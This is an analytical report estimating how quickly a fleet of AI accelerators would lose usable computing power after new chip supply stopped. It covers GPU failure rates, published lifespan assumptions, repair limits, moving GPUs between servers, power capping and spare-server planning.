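If 1% of GPUs fail each year, the number of working GPUs hardly changes in five years, but a third of servers have at least one failed GPU. Racks with every GPU working become rare almost at once. Racks that can run without eight of their GPUs stay usable much longer, until the average number of failures per rack approaches eight. At a 3% annual failure rate, the share of these racks still usable drops from 83% after three years to 30% after five.

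These shares apply if nobody moves GPUs between servers. Owners could raise them by consolidating healthy GPUs into fewer, complete servers. Failures also tend to cluster in a small number of servers, which leaves more of the others complete than the table shows. Many jobs don't need a complete server. A model that fits on one, two or four GPUs can run on a server where seven still work, so a cutoff would do less harm to everyday inference than to the largest training runs.

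Failures in other parts can also take healthy accelerators out of service. A failed baseboard removes eight GPUs at once, and a coolant leak or a broken switch can stop a whole rack. A count of failed GPUs doesn't include these losses. An estimate that included them would need a separate loss rate for each shared part, and operators have published even less about those parts than about GPUs.

If the staff, software or small parts needed to restore servers became scarce along with new accelerators, a cluster's usable computing power could fall much faster than its number of surviving chips. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, 20 servers drop out every hour. If each is back or replaced within a day, about 480 are missing at any moment, or 0.4% of the total. If no failed server ever returned, only a quarter of them would be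 left after a year. This second case is extreme, because most such failures need only a restart or a reset.

### Decay rates in published models

The clearest published assumption about how quickly GPUs fail comes from Epoch AI's older analysis of NVIDIA's installed computing power, which covers the period to early 2025. Epoch AI assumed that GPU lifespans are normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About two thirds of GPUs would then fail between 3.5 and 6.5 years of age. The five-year figure is roughly the geometric mean of estimates ranging from three years to more than nine, and the standard deviation comes from estimates by the research group AI Impacts.

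Epoch AI also tested mean lifetimes of three and nine years, which made little difference to its estimates. The stock grew 2.3-fold a year in every case. The total for early 2025 was 3 × 10²¹ operations per second with a three-year mean and 4 × 10²¹ with a nine-year mean.

This is true only while the stock is growing. The table applies the same three curves to a stock that grew 2.5-fold a year until new accelerators stopped arriving.

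| Mean lifespan | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 4% |
| 5 years | 73% | 29% |
| 9 years | 99% | 94% |

The assumed lifespan of accelerators changed the estimate of today's stock by about a quarter, but it changes the projected share still working five years after a cutoff from almost none to almost all. Lifespan is therefore the main unknown in projecting the effect of a cutoff, even though it is a minor detail in forecasts of growth.

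The central case of five years shrinks the stock faster than the Titan case, which leaves 79% after three years and 45% after five. It would mean that accelerators in general have shorter lives than those in a fleet with a known manufacturing defect. The evidence behind it is also weak. For Titan, Epoch AI uses a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU. On 18,688 GPUs, that would produce about 6,400 failures a year, or nearly 39,000 in six years, but Min and colleagues' data contain only 4,220 failures among the older GPUs and very few among the newer ones. The 2.9 years may be the average age of the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the GPUs that didn't fail.

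Epoch AI derives an average H100 lifespan of nine years from the 268 GPU-related failures in the Llama 3 run, but an average time between interruptions is no reason to expect failures to cluster around that age. If GPUs failed at a constant rate with the same average lifespan, 58% would be left after five years, compared with 94% under the bell curve. The shape of the survival curve can therefore matter as much as its mean. Epoch AI notes that the failures on both machines were not necessarily catastrophic and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds on lifespan.

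The assumption may also have had little effect on Epoch AI's published numbers. Its table of computing power by chip generation lists 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for the Pascal generation in every quarter from late 2018 to late 2024. With a mean lifespan of five years, only about a tenth of those chips should have been left by the end of that period, so the figures don't seem to include the losses that the method describes.

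In its newer sales data, Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, but it uses this range mainly to justify starting NVIDIA's data in 2022 and doesn't deduct any losses. If every accelerator were scrapped at a fixed age within that range, the whole stock would be gone three to six years after new deliveries stopped. In another dataset, on who uses the chips, Epoch AI assumes that the accelerators OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for multiple years, because OpenAI mostly signs long contracts. Epoch AI doesn't specify how many of these chips fail before the contracts end.

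AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that more efficient chips and higher chip production would increase the world's stock 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Losing 9% of the existing stock each year would lower that growth only to 2.16-fold, a smaller change than the uncertainty in the sales estimates. Without new chips, the same 9% annual loss would remove more than a third of the stock in five years.

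## How far could repair, spare parts and gentler use slow the loss?

After a cutoff, repairs could keep most of the equipment around the accelerators running, but nobody outside a chip factory can fix a dead processor or memory stack. Owners could recover some working GPUs by moving them off failed boards. They could also slow wear from heat by running chips at lower power, though the chips would then run more slowly.

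### Parts around the chip

NVIDIA lets customers replace power supplies, fans, drives, ordinary memory modules and some network cards in its eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 servers. Its list of customer-replaceable parts doesn't include the GPUs, the baseboard that carries them or the network cards that link them to the rest of the cluster. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* covers similar parts for the newer server and has no procedure for replacing a GPU.

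Owners can do fewer repairs themselves on a rack-scale machine. NVIDIA (2025) lists only three customer-replaceable parts for the GB200 rack: power supplies, the modules that manage them and cache drives. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* allow only trained technicians to replace most of the large parts in such a rack. The last column of the table applies if only accelerator production has stopped.

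| Part | Who replaces it | GPUs idle until then | Supply after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan or power supply | Owner | Usually none, because there are extras | Good |
| Drive or memory module | Owner, in most cases | 4 or 8 | Good, but expensive in 2026 |
| Optical cable | Owner | Up to a whole job | Good |
| Coolant manifold | Trained technician | Up to 72 | Fair, since it contains no chips |
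| NVLink switch tray | Trained technician | Up to 72 | Poor |
| GPU baseboard | Technician | 8 | Poor |
| Rack compute tray | Trained technician | 4 | None, except from other racks |

The makers of fans, drives, pumps and optical cables would probably stay in business, because ordinary data centres use these parts too. Baseboards and NVLink switches fit only one generation of machine. The switch chips also need the same kind of advanced factory as GPUs, so whatever stopped the supply of GPUs might also stop the supply of switch chips. An owner preparing for a cutoff would do better to stock up on baseboards and switch trays than on fans.

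These parts already cause many interruptions. *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes most NVLink faults on Reflection's GB300s to failed switches and most sudden server crashes to power faults. Several power events stopped the entire fleet. The provider fixed most of the power faults promptly because it had working parts and staff.

### What can be repaired on an accelerator

An accelerator module is a small circuit board with the chip package in the middle and power components around it. A workshop can replace a broken component on the board, but the package is much harder to open. Roark's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping* explains that HBM sits in the package on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between memory and processor. Each HBM stack has more than a thousand data connections. Replacing a stack would mean detaching it without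 damaging those connections or the neighbouring processor, so field repair is limited to the parts outside the package.

The GPU can still swap faulty rows of memory for spare ones. According to Roark, the swap takes effect only after the operator cuts power to the whole server and starts it again. Restarting a cloud customer's virtual machine isn't enough.

Blackwell GPUs can also replace an entire memory channel, if they have a spare one. According to NVIDIA, this happens on the third attempt to remap a row in the same bank. If one part of the processor's own cache has more than two or four distinct uncorrectable errors, depending on the type of protection, this sets a flag that can qualify the GPU for return.

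A GPU that exceeds NVIDIA's limits, which determine when a customer can get a replacement, may still be able to compute. An owner who couldn't replace it might keep using it for work that can tolerate crashes. That would be risky, and Roark tells customers to stop using a GPU immediately if it can't record a pending memory repair.

### Warranties and independent workshops

NVIDIA's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a GPU that fails within that time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). About 90% of the world's accelerators will be under three years old at the end of 2026. If no new ones arrived after that, all would be too old for a three-year warranty by the end of 2029.

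NVIDIA offers to ship replacements for some hardware on the next business day once an engineer has confirmed the fault and the customer's support contract. But this service depends on a stock of replacements, which would gradually run out after a cutoff. Oak Ridge had the same problem when it needed thousands of replacement GPUs for Titan after production had ended.

China already has an independent repair trade for AI chips. NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted products there, so about a dozen small companies repair them, mostly H100s and A100s. One Shenzhen firm repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. Its services include diagnosing and repairing circuit-board and memory faults, but BNN Bloomberg's report doesn't specify whether any workshop replaces HBM.

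The firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 to repair a GPU. At October 2026 rents, an A100 earns about 97 cents an hour after cash costs, so even a $2,800 repair would pay for itself in four months of full use. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent repairs.

Repair capacity is a bigger problem. The world will have roughly 32 to 38 million accelerators at the end of 2026, so a loss of 1% a year would mean more than 300,000 failures. Repairing them all would take more than 50 workshops the size of that Shenzhen firm, though some would be beyond repair.

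Industry sources in China also say that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. The estimate may be right for the GPUs that workshops receive, but it is poor evidence about a whole fleet because workshops see mainly GPUs that have broken.

### Moving good GPUs between servers

When a baseboard fails, it can leave eight working GPUs unusable. Technicians can use them to replace failed GPUs on working boards elsewhere in the data centre, a practice known as cannibalization.

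Replacing a GPU is feasible but fiddly. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* requires technicians to take out the power supplies, front fans and drives first, and to use a special jig and a torque screwdriver. Dell also publishes a procedure for removing a single failed H100. Technicians must remove all the GPUs to reach a B200 baseboard, according to Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard*. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* requires fresh heat-conducting material and prohibits using any GPU or board with damaged connectors.

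Suppose a company has 1,000 eight-GPU servers, and that 2% of the GPUs and 2% of the baseboards still working fail each year. After five years, 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, of each are left. If nobody moves anything, a GPU is usable only if both it and its original board work:

8,000 × 0.904 × 0.904 ≈ 6,537 GPUs.

If technicians move healthy GPUs to healthy boards, about 7,231 GPUs are usable, because the 904 healthy boards have room for almost exactly that many. Moving about 695 GPUs therefore makes about that many more usable. The table also gives results for other failure rates.

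| Failing each year | Usable GPUs, no moves | Usable GPUs, with moves | Complete servers, no moves | Complete servers, with moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GPUs, no boards | 7,231 | 7,231 | 446 | 904 |
| 1% of GPUs, 2% of boards | 6,877 | 7,231 | 605 | 904 |
| 2% of GPUs, 2% of boards | 6,537 | 7,231 | 403 | 904 |
| 2% of GPUs, 10% of boards | 4,270 | 4,724 | 263 | 590 |

With both rates at 2%, moving parts between servers adds 11% to the number of usable GPUs but more than doubles the number of complete servers. Cannibalization would therefore help large training jobs much more than small inference jobs. It can't help once every working baseboard is full. In the last row, about 2,500 healthy GPUs have no baseboard to plug into, and each spare baseboard would make eight of them usable again.

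The example assumes that moving a GPU never damages anything. Ruining a stranded GPU would matter little, since it was already idle, but damaging a board could strand seven other GPUs. The GPUs and boards must also be of the same type, so a company with several generations of hardware would have several smaller pools of parts.

Cannibalization is coarser in a GB300 rack, because Lenovo's procedures replace a whole tray of four GPUs at a time. If 2% of GPUs fail each year, 67% of trays will still have all four working after five years. An owner of 1,000 racks could combine those trays into 668 complete racks, or about 904 if technicians could move single GPUs. Without moving any parts, the owner would probably have one complete rack or none. The working GPUs left on incomplete trays could still do smaller jobs.

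### Running chips slower and cooler

An owner can set a limit on how much power a GPU draws. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested H100s and H200s at limits from 200 to 700 watts. On large matrix multiplications, each additional 100 watts above 500 made the GPUs only 10% faster. A GPU limited to 500 watts therefore runs at

1 ÷ (1.1 × 1.1) ≈ 83%

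of full speed while using 29% less power.

How much a lower power limit slows a chip depends on the work. In a test limited by memory speed, the H100 kept its full bandwidth even at 200 watts, while the H200, which has faster memory, slowed down at 300 watts and below. The matrix test used 64-bit numbers, which are much longer than those in most AI work. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) also tested language models and found that no single power limit was best for every program and chip. For the 1,000-watt B200, NVIDIA advertises settings that cut power use by up to 15% and reduce performance by at most 3%.

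Running a chip at lower power slows heat-driven wear by lowering its temperature. If the coolant is at 30°C and an H100 reaches 70°C at 700 watts, the chip is 40 degrees hotter than the coolant. That difference is roughly proportional to power, so at 500 watts it falls to 28.6 degrees and the chip runs at 58.6°C. By the Arrhenius relation, heat-driven wear is then about 2.3 times slower if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but only 1.4 times slower if it is 0.3 electronvolts.

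The lower limit would also help solder joints last longer. If the chip cools to the coolant's temperature whenever a job stops, each temperature swing shrinks by the same 29%. With the usual fatigue exponent of 2, a joint survives about twice as many cycles. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024) found in records from a working supercomputer that GPUs with power limits ran cooler and had smaller temperature swings. The paper suggests that these GPUs may last longer but didn't measure their lifespans.

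Power limits may benefit the memory (HBM) less than the processor. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the memory ran at the same frequency under every limit, and that the processor took most of the cut in power. The memory would gain mainly from sitting beside a cooler processor.

Whether an owner should accept the lower speed depends on how the chips would otherwise fail. The most favourable assumption is that heat drives every failure and the limit makes wear 2.3 times slower. Even then, if 1% of the chips would fail each year at full power, the stock would deliver 95% of its original computing power after five years, compared with 81% under the limit. The limit would be a mistake in that case, because almost every chip would have survived without it.

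If the chips instead aged like Titan's, the stock would deliver about 45% of its original full-power output after five years at full power, and 74% after five years at 500 watts. The 500-watt stock would begin to deliver more than the full-power stock after about three years. Both would do about the same total work over the five years, but the 500-watt stock would end with twice as many working chips.

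A power limit therefore makes sense for an owner who expects the chips to wear out and needs them for more than three years. Software can change the limit at any time, but if the owner runs the chips at full speed until failures begin to rise, lowering the limit then can't undo the aging that has already happened.

### How many spares a cluster needs

The number of spares needed depends on how often servers fail and how long they are out of service. If ten fail each day and each is out for half a day, five are out on average. To allow for days with more failures than usual, Wan and colleagues at ByteDance use past failure rates to calculate how many servers are likely to fail at once, and keep enough standby servers to cover 99% of cases.

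Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each interruption takes one server out for a day, this method gives six standbys for 1,000 servers. For 10,000 servers it gives about 35, rather than 60, because the number out at once varies proportionally less in a larger group.

Pattabiraman and colleagues used their AIReSim program to simulate a job running on 4,096 servers. The job can draw on three reserves: warm standbys inside the job, other idle servers in a working pool, and a spare pool of servers that do other work until the job needs them. They conclude that 32 extra servers in the working pool are enough, but they give the total as 4,160, which is 64 extra.

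The default settings favour the larger number because they imply about 72 failures a day. An automated repair takes two hours, and if a fifth of the servers then need a two-day manual repair, about 35 are out of service at any time. A reserve of 32 would often run out, although the job could borrow from the 200 servers in the spare pool. The paper describes its failure rates as consistent with those of Llama 3's training run, but they come to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 in that run. A cluster as reliable as Meta's would need fewer spares. In the simulation, restart time after a failure affected total training time more than the number of spares did.

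Operators of smaller clusters keep larger reserves. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a job on 60 servers that had four spares and hardware problems almost every week. Reflection uses 16 of the 18 trays in each GB300 rack for its main job and gives the other two less urgent work until it needs them. This reserve is 11% of its GPUs, though it also lets staff choose the best-performing trays for the main job. Repaired servers must pass a test of two hours or more before they return to service.

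Cui and colleagues give the highest figure for spares. In one of their simulations, an 800-GPU job needs 20% extra GPUs if recovery takes 40 minutes and 5% if it takes five minutes. The 20% figure seems too high for the stated failure rate of 1% an hour. Even if that rate applies to each GPU separately, a 40-minute recovery would leave only five or six GPUs down at a time on average, far fewer than the 160 spares.

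A cluster can also have fewer usable spares than it appears to. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-GPU cluster where operators ran small jobs on servers with known problems to keep those servers out of large jobs. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, so the cluster's three spares were often these problem servers.

All these reserves assume that most failed servers return to service. After a cutoff, a server with a dead GPU would stay out of service unless technicians moved in a working one. If 1% of GPUs failed each year in the 4,096-server cluster, about 316 servers would lose at least one GPU in the first year, and a reserve of 64 servers would run out in under 11 weeks. If technicians combined the remaining GPUs into complete servers, the cluster would lose only about 41 servers' worth of GPUs a year, and the same reserve would last about a year and a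 half.

### What could make the losses worse

Cannibalization works best when different parts fail in different servers. A defect shared by one generation would make the same part scarce everywhere, as in the table's last row. Patel and Nishball give an early example, the unreliable copper wiring in GB200 racks. The wiring comes in cartridges, which technicians can replace while spares are available. If a similar weakness appeared only after production had stopped, owners would have to take working cartridges from other racks, leaving those incomplete.

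A fault in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, could stop thousands of accelerators on the same day. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, lists firmware and uneven hardware among the main difficulties of running fleets of that size. Bad firmware usually leaves the chip undamaged, so an owner who has kept the previous version may be able to reinstall it. The danger is greater if the fault prevents the device from starting or if only the manufacturer can write a fix. Owners can limit the damage by trying each update on a few servers first.

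A single failure does more damage in a rack-scale machine. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has one link to each of 18 switch chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). A broken switch chip therefore removes one link from each of the 72 GPUs and may stop the job. During Reflection's reinforcement learning run, one fault took down several racks at once.

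Better software can reduce the number of spare racks a large job needs. In simulations in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a large job needed 90 spare racks to avoid pauses if it dropped every copy of the model that had lost a GPU. It needed 16 if the damaged copies could continue with fewer GPUs, and none if the remaining GPUs in those copies could also draw extra power to keep up. The extra power would make those GPUs run hotter.

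Owners could also lose the manufacturer's help before they lose many chips. NVIDIA's support contracts can't be transferred to another company, so the buyer of a used server needs a new one. If NVIDIA closed, or a government barred it from serving some customers, the affected owners would have no official source of firmware fixes, diagnostic tools or parts. An NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But the article that quotes the spokesperson also describes H100s and A100s that have run around the clock in China for years, and independent workshops that repair them.
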